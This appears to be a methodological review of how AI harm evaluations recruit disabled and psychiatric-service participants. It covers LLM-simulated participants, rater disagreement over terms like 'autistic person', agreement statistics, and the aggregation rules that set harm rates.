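| Individuals invited through contacts or a newsletter | They can stay with a project for years | People outside the team's circles | Nobody |
| An organization with elected leaders | It can commit to a position on members' behalf | Non-members, and minorities among the members | Its members |
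| An employee network | Quick, and familiar with the product | People without jobs, and those who hide a condition at work | Nobody formally, though the employer has influence |
| An online panel | Large numbers | People who are offline or whom the platform doesn't serve | Nobody |

Jenkins and colleagues advertised for consultants in a newsletter for a university's public involvement committee, and the same five stayed from the first discussion to the published article. The team valued this continuity, but people who read such a newsletter have already shown an interest in research.

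Online panels are less neutral than they look. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a comparison of simulated and real users, recruited most of its participants through the online platform Prolific. Prolific had too few people in Nigeria, so the researchers asked participants there to bring in acquaintances. *AI From the Margins* recruited through community centres and word of mouth, and its participants told the researchers to try mosques as well.

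In the strict sense, only the elected leaders can speak for anyone else. An officer of a blind people's organization can agree to a compromise for other blind people, and members who dislike it can vote the officer out. A blind woman on an online panel can only report how an answer struck her. Táíwò's objection still applies to elected leaders, since they are often better educated than their members, but the members can replace them.

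In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), ordinary citizens on a British AI advisory panel write that they are not technology experts but are "experts in our own lives". That is a good reason to ask them what the public wants, but their expertise doesn't help much with a rubric about psychosis if none of them has experienced it.

A sensible team would probably consult individuals to discover harms, because an experience can be worth testing for even if it is unusual. It would then consult a representative organization before settling a disputed rule.

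### The people staff kept out

Teams often can't approach people directly. To find recent psychiatric inpatients for the VOICE questionnaire, Rose and her colleagues had to go through nurses and social workers, who routinely excluded anyone they considered too vulnerable or "chaotic". Staff sometimes cited a "lack of capacity", meaning the person couldn't make the decision themselves, but Rose notes that staff hadn't necessarily done the assessment English law sets out for this. She adds that staff may also have left out people without a secure right to live in the country in order to protect them.

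Rose thinks the patients whom staff held back from the groups had probably experienced the most coercive care, and she acknowledges that the questionnaire doesn't represent that experience. A reviewer would not have found this gap in the usual table of demographics, because the groups were balanced by gender, ethnicity, age and sexuality.

Rose also doubts that better quotas would be enough. Black people in Britain are more likely than others to be detained and to enter mental health services through the police, while both researchers who ran the study were white. At a separate consultation, Black and minority ethnic service users questioned the research itself. In one conversation, they said researchers should "stop treating us as guinea pigs, as the problem" and study themselves instead. Adding more Black participants to a focus group wouldn't address this objection, because the researchers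 would still choose what to study.

A team testing crisis chatbots could easily repeat the mistake by recruiting through clinics, or by accepting only people who have been well for a year. Both rules are well meant, since people in an acute crisis may be unable to take part. One service user told Rose's team that they could never have completed VOICE in hospital because they had been too unwell. Another found VOICE simplistic and thought it treated service users as stupid. When someone is too unwell to take part, a team can ask again later instead of letting a nurse decide that the person will never be suitable.

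Relatives and professionals often answer for people whom others consider unable to answer. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten caregivers and professionals, none of whom had Down syndrome, to judge a system that simulates people with the condition. They defend caregivers as a reliable proxy when the person can't give direct feedback, citing questionnaires on which parents reported accurately. Caregivers may be reliable on a child's physical health, but it is less safe to rely on them for judgements about respect, and many adults with Down syndrome can say for themselves whether a portrayal insults them. Wu and colleagues say they hope to involve people with Down syndrome more closely in future.

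### Can a model stand in for the group?

Simulating participants seems to avoid all these problems. A team can instruct a language model to answer as a blind woman and get a hundred replies within minutes, without going through gatekeepers or distressing anyone.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tests whether language models can speak for identity groups. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 answers per question. They expected the models to resemble the imitators,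 because text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders.

For the question of what it is like to be such a person in American society, the researchers made 24 comparisons of the answers, using six measures for each of the four models. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what group members wrote.

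| Simulated identity | What life is like | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Simulated non-binary people kept describing how others ignored their pronouns, while real non-binary people explained that pronouns were complicated and that some of them used more than one set. Increasing the randomness of the output didn't fix the lack of variety, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

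These counts are less precise than they look because the six measures partly overlap. The vision group also included colour-blind people. A model given the prompt "impaired vision" will probably portray someone blind, so part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers defined the group.

Wang and colleagues' least worrying result came from the tasks closest to AI evaluation, which involved labelling, such as judging whether a phrase is toxic. Models simulating a group showed no tendency to answer like outsiders on these tasks, because identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models. They suggest simulation may be acceptable for some labelling that would cost too much to do by hand. But they ran those tasks only for race and gender, so the finding doesn't cover disabled raters.

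Newer work is more favourable when the model has a lot of information about the person it simulates. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults each gave a two-hour interview and completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to other questions from a national social survey.

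| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only demographic details, as in the instruction to "answer as a blind woman", did barely better than giving everyone the same answer. The improvement came from adding what people had reported about themselves, and survey answers helped as much as the interview did. A team could use a simulation like this to estimate how people it has already questioned at length would answer further questions, but it can't replace asking them in the first place.

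Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, are more sceptical even of detailed simulations. They removed the average human answer to each question and checked how well models predicted each person's difference from it. Across four datasets, the predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of those differences. In all four, guessing the average for everybody was more accurate than using the model. Random error can't explain the failure, because in the dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61.2% of the variation was stable.

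The two studies' results may differ partly because they asked different questions. In that dataset, the model captured far more of people's individual views on government policies than on anything else, and Park's survey has many questions about politics and social attitudes. Knowing a person's politics may not help much in predicting whether they will find a particular sentence patronizing. Neither study asked anyone to judge harmful chatbot answers.

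Results from simulating whole groups are mixed too. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), swapping the identity in the prompt changed a model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and the change did not move them towards the group's real answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that simulated non-binary people still described themselves in less varied terms than most other simulated groups did.

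Simulation is easier to defend for producing test prompts, where a team wants variety and a person will check the results. Even there, identity labels may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from prompts without them, such as random descriptions of people's pets and favourite meals. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that shows designers how their assumptions about neurodivergent users affect an interface, rules out using its simulation as a substitute for participation. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of people's views would not fulfil their right to a say.

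### What it costs to take part

Wang and colleagues accept one non-financial reason for simulation, that real participants may have to read distressing material. The four DisaBench annotators each made about 260 ratings, looking for insults and bad advice aimed at disabled people like themselves. Jenkins's consultants called an early draft of the psychosis questionnaire "devastating" and asked for positive items alongside the negative ones. Jenkins's team recommends warning people about upsetting material beforehand, agreeing on how to handle distress, and meeting each person alone before the first group session. A rubric needs bad examples, but a team can mix them with harmless ones and let people skip a topic without giving a reason.

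Taking part can also do people good. One consultant described it as healing and felt less alone, and another found it powerful to hear about other people's experiences. A third said it had helped, but she asked what would happen to her after the study and how it would "actually benefit" her.

Joining a panel on psychosis also means disclosing a diagnosis. Rose points out that most people with a psychiatric diagnosis probably try hard to hide it. All five consultants on the psychosis scale are named as authors, which gives them proper credit but makes the disclosure permanent. A team could offer a pseudonym, but then the person couldn't list the work on a CV. In an employee network, a manager may also learn about a member's condition.

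Some participants may risk retaliation for what they disclose. In the VOICE focus groups, former patients described treatment on one ward that Rose considered close to abuse. They let the researchers tell the head of the hospital trust on condition that no patient was named, because they feared a backlash if they were admitted again. Conditions on the ward seemed to improve, at least for a while. An evaluation team that asks users how a crisis service treated them should expect to hear similar accounts and should decide in advance how to respond.

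Deciding what to pay participants is difficult even for teams that want to be generous. Wang and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and Park and colleagues paid $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. These are ordinary rates for answering questions. Someone who finds a fault in a rubric that no employee could have noticed is doing a consultant's work, and should arguably earn at least as much as a clinician on the same project. But many disabled people receive benefits that shrink if they earn too much. British rules limited what Rose could pay her focus groups, and the *AI From the Margins* researcher had to keep payments below a Dutch threshold. Because a higher fee could leave a participant worse off, a team has to ask about benefits before it sets the rate.

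The right format depends on who is coming. DisaBench held one-hour workshops online, which suits people who tire quickly or can't travel. *AI From the Margins* held sessions for three to four hours a week over four weeks in a neighbourhood centre, with food that people could take home. That suits people who distrust video calls or don't have access to them, but few people with chronic fatigue could manage it. Participants in *AI From the Margins* could see the recordings, set boundaries about what they discussed, refuse to meet policy workers, and conclude that AI was the wrong solution to their problem.

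None of these projects compared people who had such protections with people who didn't, so nobody knows which protections prevent distress. Even if the right to stop or skip doesn't prevent it, that right lets participants decide what they can cope with, whereas Rose's nurses had decided for them.

### When participation is for show

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a project look legitimate without giving participants any influence. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority asked particular communities about narrow implementation details and gave them no real power to decide. According to the article, every major AI lab now runs some kind of public consultation.

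A company can honestly ask people a narrow question. For example, it can pay blind users to say whether they can follow its cooking instructions, and disclose that this was all it asked. This becomes participation-washing if the company then announces that blind people helped design its safety policy.

*To be truly participative* says that the EU's AI Act requires stakeholder involvement, but Sharvari Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes those requirements as limited. The Act's provisions on risk management and on assessing effects on people's rights do not explicitly require stakeholder involvement. Bondre also writes that even well-run consultations rarely end with a decision not to build something, because the same funders pay for the product and the consultation.

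People with good intentions can also leave participants with little. In *AI From the Margins*, participants wrote rules for healthcare, wanted a petition and insisted that the rules be put into practice. The final session, with municipal staff, was meant to produce policy guidelines, but it became a conversation about why healthcare was failing the participants and produced no guidelines. The paper treats this as a result in its own right because it exposed how unequal the two sides were. That may be fair for a first meeting, but a company could say the same about any consultation that changed nothing, and the participants had asked for something more definite.

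At that session, some policy workers were frustrated that participants knew so little about AI. Participants could as easily have complained about the policy workers, who knew little about what participants had been through. AI developers could do some of the learning themselves. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for building lived experience into the design and development of AI systems.

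Better-informed developers would probably ask better questions and waste less of people's time. Jenkins, who has no personal experience of psychosis, wrote that working with the consultants made him more aware of his blind spots. But a developer who has learned a little may feel qualified to answer on other people's behalf. Disability simulations, such as blindfolding sighted designers, have had this problem. According to *NeuroDivSim*, people can mistake the exercise for lived experience, and some come away with a lower opinion of what disabled people can do.

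## How much do members of the same group disagree about harm, and why?

Disabled people disagree about what they should be called. Some criticize "disabled people", identity-first language that treats disability as part of who someone is, and some criticize "people with disabilities", person-first language that puts the person before the condition. A developer has to choose a term before asking them for their views, and a rubric on respectful language has to prefer one or accept both.

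### Disabled people or people with disabilities

Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022), in *Should I Say "Disabled People" or "People with Disabilities"?*, surveyed 519 disabled people in 23 countries. Of these, 49% preferred identity-first language, 33% preferred person-first language and 18% had no preference. Two respondents picked at random would give the same answer about 38% of the time (0.49² + 0.33² + 0.18² = 0.38). An evaluation team might mistake this difference in preference for unreliable rating.

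Some of the disagreement follows national custom. According to GSDRC, a research service on international development, people in the UK prefer "disabled people" because the phrase fits the social model, in which society disables people who have impairments. People in many developing countries prefer person-first language, which the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also uses. A rule that penalized a chatbot for writing "persons with disabilities" would therefore penalize wording from the title of a treaty that disabled people's organizations helped to negotiate.

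People can prefer one phrase without finding the other harmful. An online survey asked 902 neurodivergent people how much they liked various terms for their own diagnoses and how offensive they found each one. For most conditions, respondents liked identity-first terms more and found them less offensive. Stuttering and Tourette syndrome were exceptions, so a rule favoring identity-first terms would be wrong for some people even if it applied only to neurodivergent people.

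### Autistic adults, parents and professionals

Surveys of autistic adults differ widely on whether most prefer identity-first language ("autistic person") or person-first language ("person with autism"). *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* cites a study in which 87% preferred identity-first language, and *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults* gives a figure of 62%. But when Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands to choose the term they liked best, 68.3% chose person-first language. So did 82.5% of 286 parents of autistic children. A team that asked only the parents would have correctly identified the majority view among these autistic adults but overestimated how many held it.

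Younger Dutch adults, and those with more autistic traits, were slightly more likely to prefer terms that put autism first, such as "autistic person". Country may matter more than age or traits. Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022) noted in *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* that earlier academic studies had covered only the UK and Australia, which is a narrow basis for claims about what autistic people want. They add that the debate now extends to other terms, such as "high-functioning".

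The usual argument for person-first language is that people are more than their disabilities. Bosman and Thijs (2023), in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community*, quote the autism advocate Lydia X. Z. Brown's reply that anyone who needs the word "person" as a reminder already doubted that autistic people were people. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* reports another objection. Writers use person-first language more often for disabled children than for other children, and most often for stigmatized traits, so the phrasing may signal that something is wrong.

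Part of this argument can be tested. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, had 238 people aged 18 to 30 rate how important various traits were to the identity of a person described in either person-first or identity-first language. The choice of language made no difference to their ratings. If that holds more widely, person-first language does little to make readers see past a disability. We can't infer much from this result about whether a phrase is disrespectful, because that depends on how the person it describes takes it.

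A rule that sorts terms only into person-first and identity-first could also go wrong. *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* cites a study in which people with an autism diagnosis liked "autistic", "autistic person" and "person on the autism spectrum" equally well. They preferred all three to "person with autism", even though "person on the autism spectrum" is also person-first.

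People on both sides of the disagreement over person-first and identity-first language correct others. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* says person-first language is still so standard in most professional circles that many people find others correcting how they talk about themselves. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* warns that identity-first language can alienate autistic people who prefer other terms and feel policed for using them.

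Autistic adults, parents and professionals also disagree about what treatment should achieve. Jim Sinclair, an autistic advocate, wrote that autism is "a way of being" and that nobody can separate it from the person. On that view, using therapy to make a child seem less autistic is an attempt to replace the child with someone else. The dispute centres on applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that typically uses rewards to encourage some behaviours and reduce others.

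Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how to stop her son from flapping his hands in class. A therapist might approve of a step-by-step plan. An autistic adult who spent years hiding the same habit might call the plan harmful, and the mother may mainly want other children to stop bullying her son. The percentages on wording don't measure how many people would take each position, because a parent who says "person with autism" may still oppose training a child to keep still.

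### Seven stories and 276 annotations

Smith and colleagues asked participants to mark ableist phrases in short stories, and took several steps that should have reduced disagreement. All 110 participants had a university degree and some previous training on disability or diversity. They all read the same definition of ableism and at least somewhat agreed with it. They then completed a tutorial with attention checks before rating each sentence of a story about someone with a disability like their own.

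The seven surveys, one for each type of disability, produced 276 annotations, 210 on sentences and 66 on whole stories. Agreement was still low. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and a rank-based measure that is higher when people put the sentences in a similar order.

| Story about | Fleiss' kappa | Rank-based agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual or learning disability | 0.396 | 0.535 |
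| Neurological disability | 0.327 | 0.471 |
| Deafness | 0.309 | 0.444 |
| Blindness | 0.303 | 0.376 |
| Mental health condition | 0.292 | 0.458 |
| Autism | 0.180 | 0.463 |
| Reduced mobility | 0.175 | 0.246 |

The autistic and reduced-mobility groups have almost the same kappa but very different rank-based scores. The autistic participants probably agreed on which sentences were worse, but not on how bad a sentence must be before it counts as ableist. The participants with reduced mobility agreed on neither. But each survey used a single story of five to eight sentences, so a different story about mobility might have produced a very different score.

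In one disputed sentence, Emily, a blind character, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants in the second part of the study called the sentence ableist because it praises a blind person for something ordinary. The others may have thought that anybody can enjoy making coffee.

Participants agreed more about whole stories. In five of the seven surveys, more than half thought that the story contained ableism. Some agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had kept generating stories until at least two of three pilot readers with the relevant disability found ableism in them. The lack of a majority in the other two surveys is more surprising.

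"The same group" here means people who shared one disability, but they could differ in many other ways. About 75% of participants had more than one disability, so a person who rated the autism story might also use a wheelchair.

Agreement was lower still among people judging reclaimed slurs, which some members of the insulted group use among themselves with affection or pride. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at LGBTQ people, Black people and women, and had six to nine members of the relevant group rate each set. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 respectively. The researchers recruited through organizations for people who work in AI, so the raters disagreed this much despite similar education and professional backgrounds.

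### Agreement within a group and across groups

Safety tests typically had only three to five raters per conversation, which made this kind of disagreement hard to study. In the part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) that allows the closest comparison of groups, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating from that person.

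Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". A company safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert was usually stricter, labelling 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd's majority did not. The reverse happened for 4%.

Several of the same researchers then asked which demographic groups had a distinct view. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare how much members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else:

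ratio = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and other raters

A ratio of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders, and a ratio above 1 means that they agree with each other more. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic details among the raters many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a result as extreme. The table shows some of the results, along with one group from a second dataset in which people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were.

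| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| People over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere (second dataset) | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

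The ratio compares how much a group's members agree with each other to how much they agree with outsiders, so it can be high even when members often disagree. White men had the highest ratio in the chatbot data, but their agreement with each other was only 0.218, and researchers usually want about 0.80. The over-50s had a ratio above 2 because they agreed a little with each other and hardly at all with anyone else. A group whose members agreed perfectly would have a ratio of only 1 if outsiders also agreed with them perfectly.

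Race mattered in the chatbot data, but age and gender on their own did not. White men shared mainly a tendency to be lenient. They called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with just under twice as often for all raters. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, which suggests that the label combines people with quite different outlooks.

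These results are only a rough guide, since nine White men can't represent White men in general. The ratio for White men was also the only one in the chatbot data that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups tested. Agreement looks much higher on some other measures in the paper, such as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Neither dataset grouped people by disability or experience of psychiatric treatment, but an evaluation team could calculate the same ratio for those groups.

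### What a demographic label predicts

A group can differ from outsiders on average even if its members vary widely. Assuming that each member resembles the average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much demographic labels help predict what a particular person will find toxic, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people in the United States.

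Researchers trained three versions of a model. The first learned each person's habits from their other ratings, the second also used their gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and the third assigned people to groups at random. The three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 for women, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men. None of the differences was statistically significant, so real demographic groups were no more useful than random ones.

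That test put demographic labels at a disadvantage, because the model already had each person's ratings of other comments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including the DICES conversations. For these new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved the predictions.

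Demographic details did help the model with people whose ratings were already in the training data, but mostly those with a unique combination of traits. The model was using the details to identify individual raters. Giving it an ID number for each rater worked much better.

Most of the texts in both studies were not about the raters' own groups. This limitation matters a lot for harm evaluations because, as the 2025 paper notes, identity seems to have the strongest effect when people rate texts about their own group, for example when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. Neither study used disability as a label, but both show that a team can't treat one blind rater's answer as the answer of blind people in general.

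### Five reasons why raters disagree

Two people can label the same item differently because one misclicked or because they disagree about what people owe each other. To find out which, a team can run a different test for each likely cause.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask raters to label some responses again weeks later | Raters contradict their own earlier labels |
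| Unclear instructions | Give a random half of the raters a clearer rule | That half agrees more |
| Missing context | Show a random half the surrounding conversation or the user's situation | That half agrees more |
| Different experience within the group | Ask beforehand about the experience that matters for the question | Ratings differ according to the answers |
| Different values | Settle the facts and the rule, then ask raters to explain their priorities | Raters still disagree, and their priorities account for it |

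**Error.** Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless raters, such as people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Speed is a reasonable warning sign, but uniform labels are less reliable because a rater can have a principled reason for them, like the psychiatrist who marked down nearly every chatbot answer for not saying that it came from an AI. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet fully separate sincere beliefs from noise.

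Blank answers can also look like disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), much of the apparent conflict arose because one annotator had not labelled most of the items. A team should count missing labels separately before drawing conclusions about people's views.

Annotators may disagree because their instructions are unclear. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer must therefore have disagreed with each of them on at least a third of the items. The newcomer may have misunderstood the rule, or the experienced annotators may have grown used to applying it narrowly. Giving all three a more precise rule would help show which, because it should largely clear up a misunderstanding.

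Chance and colleagues' raters disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed at all. They also had trouble telling reclaimed slurs that express pride from those that express camaraderie, but that distinction didn't cause most of the disagreement. Merging the two kinds raised agreement (alpha) only from 0.07 to 0.10 for the slur against LGBTQ people and from 0.18 to 0.21 for the one against women, and lowered it from 0.05 to about −0.03 for the one against Black people.

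Raters can also disagree because one of them is missing context. One post in the same study joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they chose opposite labels. A sentence of explanation might have been enough for them to agree.

More context doesn't always help raters agree. Chance and colleagues asked raters whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the targeted group and then if the author didn't. Agreement was low in both cases, at 0.18 and 0.15, so uncertainty about the author's identity can't be the main reason raters disagreed. Other missing context may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since raters couldn't see the author's profile or the conversation around the post.

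Members of the same group can disagree about harm because their experiences differ. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of their raters, who had different personal histories with slurs. A gay man who heard a slur mostly from bullies and one who heard it mostly from friends may read the same post differently. For tests of crisis chatbots, the equivalent experience is whether a person has ever called a crisis line and what happened next, which standard demographic forms don't record. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) cite work on labelling sexism in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, which is another reason to ask raters about experiences and attitudes directly related to the harm.

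Members of the same group can disagree about harm because they hold different values. Some of Smith and colleagues' participants rejected the idea of correcting stories for ableism. One wrote that disabled people are "a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for", and another objected to forcing everyone to use one set of acceptable words. A clearer definition wouldn't change their minds, because they understood the definition and disliked what the researchers wanted to do with it. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed for a similar reason.

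The distribution of ratings can suggest why people disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that ratings with a single sharp peak indicate consensus, while flat ratings or ratings with several peaks may reflect different interpretations or opposed views. For example, if 20 people rate a response from 1 to 5 and their answers cluster at 1 and 5, the average could be 3 even though few or none of them chose it. Those two peaks could come from a conflict of values or from a sentence with two possible meanings, so the team would still have to ask people why they chose their ratings.

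Disagreement usually has more than one cause, so the order in which causes are tested matters. It makes sense to fix the instructions and supply the context first, because both take little effort and any disagreement they resolve was not about harm. Letting raters read each other's reasons comes later. One autistic participant in Smith and colleagues' study saw nothing ableist in a story at first, but came to agree with parts of an annotation after reading it. The participant may have noticed something new or simply deferred to a confident explanation.

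### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings are the most useful of these tests because they show how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It also concludes that annotators have stable individual preferences, which a person can have while still answering inconsistently at times.

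A simple model shows how to separate the two. Suppose that raters choose between "harmful" and "safe", and that each has a settled view of every response but sometimes slips at random. If they all slip equally often, two raters with identical views will agree with each other exactly as often as each agrees with their own earlier labels. Any agreement below that level means their views differ. If *s* is how often raters repeat their own label and *d* is the share of responses on which two raters' settled views differ, then:

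agreement between the two = s × (1 − d) + (1 − s) × d

Suppose two raters each repeat their own labels 75% of the time and agree with each other 60% of the time. Then *d* is 0.30, so their views differ on about 30% of responses. If they repeated their own labels 95% of the time, with the same 60% agreement between them, *d* would be about 0.39. The more consistent raters' views differ more, but a table of agreement between raters would show 60% for both pairs.

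The calculation matters for DisaBench, where pairs of annotators disagreed on 27% of responses. If those annotators contradicted their own earlier ratings a quarter of the time, slips alone would make pairs disagree on about 25% of responses, leaving hardly any real disagreement to explain. They were probably more consistent than that, since they knew the categories well and were likely more careful than average. Repeat ratings would still be a good way to check Kim and colleagues' interpretation that the disagreements reflect real differences among disabled people.

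Repeat ratings have to come long enough after the originals that people don't remember their answers. Even then, consistent ratings may reflect a stable misunderstanding rather than a stable view, because someone can misread a rule the same way both times. People may also change a label for a good reason, such as having had a bad experience with a crisis line since the first rating.

### Does group membership still tell a team anything?

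A sceptic could conclude from this that companies should stop recruiting raters by group. If blind people disagree with each other about a response, and a model can't use demographics to predict anyone's rating, companies might as well hire any careful raters.

Knowing someone's group can barely help predict that person's judgment, yet a panel's group membership can greatly affect its majority judgment. Suppose that 60% of blind people and 40% of sighted people would call a piece of cooking advice harmful. A guess that a particular blind rater will object is wrong 40% of the time. But if raters judge independently, a majority of a 25-person panel will object about 85% of the time when the panel is blind and about 15% of the time when it is sighted. With three-person panels, the figures are about 65% and 35%, so a team with very few raters may miss the difference.

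Members of a group can disagree with one another and still differ, on average, from outsiders. In the first study by Phutane and colleagues, disabled people rated ableist comments nearly a point higher for ableism than non-disabled people did, a statistically significant gap. The two groups' average ratings were almost identical, at 2.23 and 2.25 out of 10, for comments the researchers had classed as non-ableist, so disabled people weren't simply rating everything higher. Disabled raters varied among themselves, but on average they distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of comment than non-disabled raters did.

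Members of a group may also agree about which harms are worse while disagreeing about how bad they are. When DisaBench's four annotators rated the test's prompts, their typical scores for harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order (a correlation of 0.99). Some of this agreement is to be expected, because averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Still, a company could ask such a group which kinds of harm to fix first and get a fairly clear answer, even if the group couldn't agree on how many responses were harmful.

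Chance and colleagues' raters usually agreed most on whether a post used the slur in a derogatory way, though alpha was still only 0.19 to 0.33. People who disagree about what a moderator should do may at least partly agree about what a speaker meant. A rubric with a separate question for each would preserve that agreement.

Broad labels are often the wrong ones. "Disabled people" includes both a deaf teenager and a man who lost his sight at 70, and there is little reason to expect them to agree on whether cooking advice is harmful. A team could use Prabhakaran and colleagues' ratio to look for a better grouping. For crisis chatbots, it could calculate the ratio for everyone who has used mental health services, then for people whom police have taken to hospital after a crisis call. If only the narrower group had a ratio clearly above 1, the team would know whose view its usual panel was likely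 to miss.

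## How can an evaluation score models when the group is divided?

Even a team with the right panel and clear instructions will have responses that some raters call harmful and others call safe. To score a model, the team needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's ratings into one label or number. This rule determines how many people have to object before a response counts as harmful.

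In DisaBench, the annotators agreed that about 67 of the 525 responses were harmful and disagreed on 143. The fifth rater called 57 of those 143 harmful. Kim and colleagues published the two middle rates in the table, and the other two were recalculated from their figures.

| Rule | Responses that count as harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must say "harmful" | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
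| Leave out the disputed responses | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| The fifth rater decides the disputed responses | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| One annotator is enough | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The highest rate is three times the lowest, although the annotators' labels are the same in every row.

The rule might also change which model looks worst, even though both published rates rank the models in the same order. Given 175 responses per model, only two sets of whole-number counts fit all of Kim and colleagues' percentages. If one annotator's objection were enough to count a response as harmful, the first set would give rates of 47% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for Grok-3 and 34% for Phi-4. Under the second set, Grok-3 would be worst at 47%, followed by Llama at 44% and Phi-4 at 29%. Kim and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of disputed responses for each model.

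### Two blind raters on a panel of ten

Suppose ten disabled people, two of them blind, rate the chatbot's advice to touch a hot pan. Both blind raters call it dangerous for blind users, and the other eight call it safe. The majority label is "safe", so a test designed to find harms to disabled people would miss this one.

| Rule | Result | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | The score, from one person's slip | Harms that only a few raters can recognize |
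| Any rater can flag | Harmful | Small groups, if the panel includes them | The difference between an objection and a mistake |
| Separate subgroup scores | Harmful to both blind raters, safe to the rest | Information about who objects | Precision, because subgroups are small |
| Soft label | 20% harmful | The size of the minority | Who is in it, and why they object |
| Jury with assigned seats | Depends on how many seats go to blind people | A deliberate choice of whose view counts | Any claim that the score is neutral |
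| Discussion | Harmful, if the blind raters persuade the others | People's reasons | Independent ratings |
| Dropping contested items | None | High agreement | The disputed harm |
| A list of harms that are never acceptable | Harmful, if the list covers burns | A minority, from being outvoted on severe harms | Flexibility in unusual cases |
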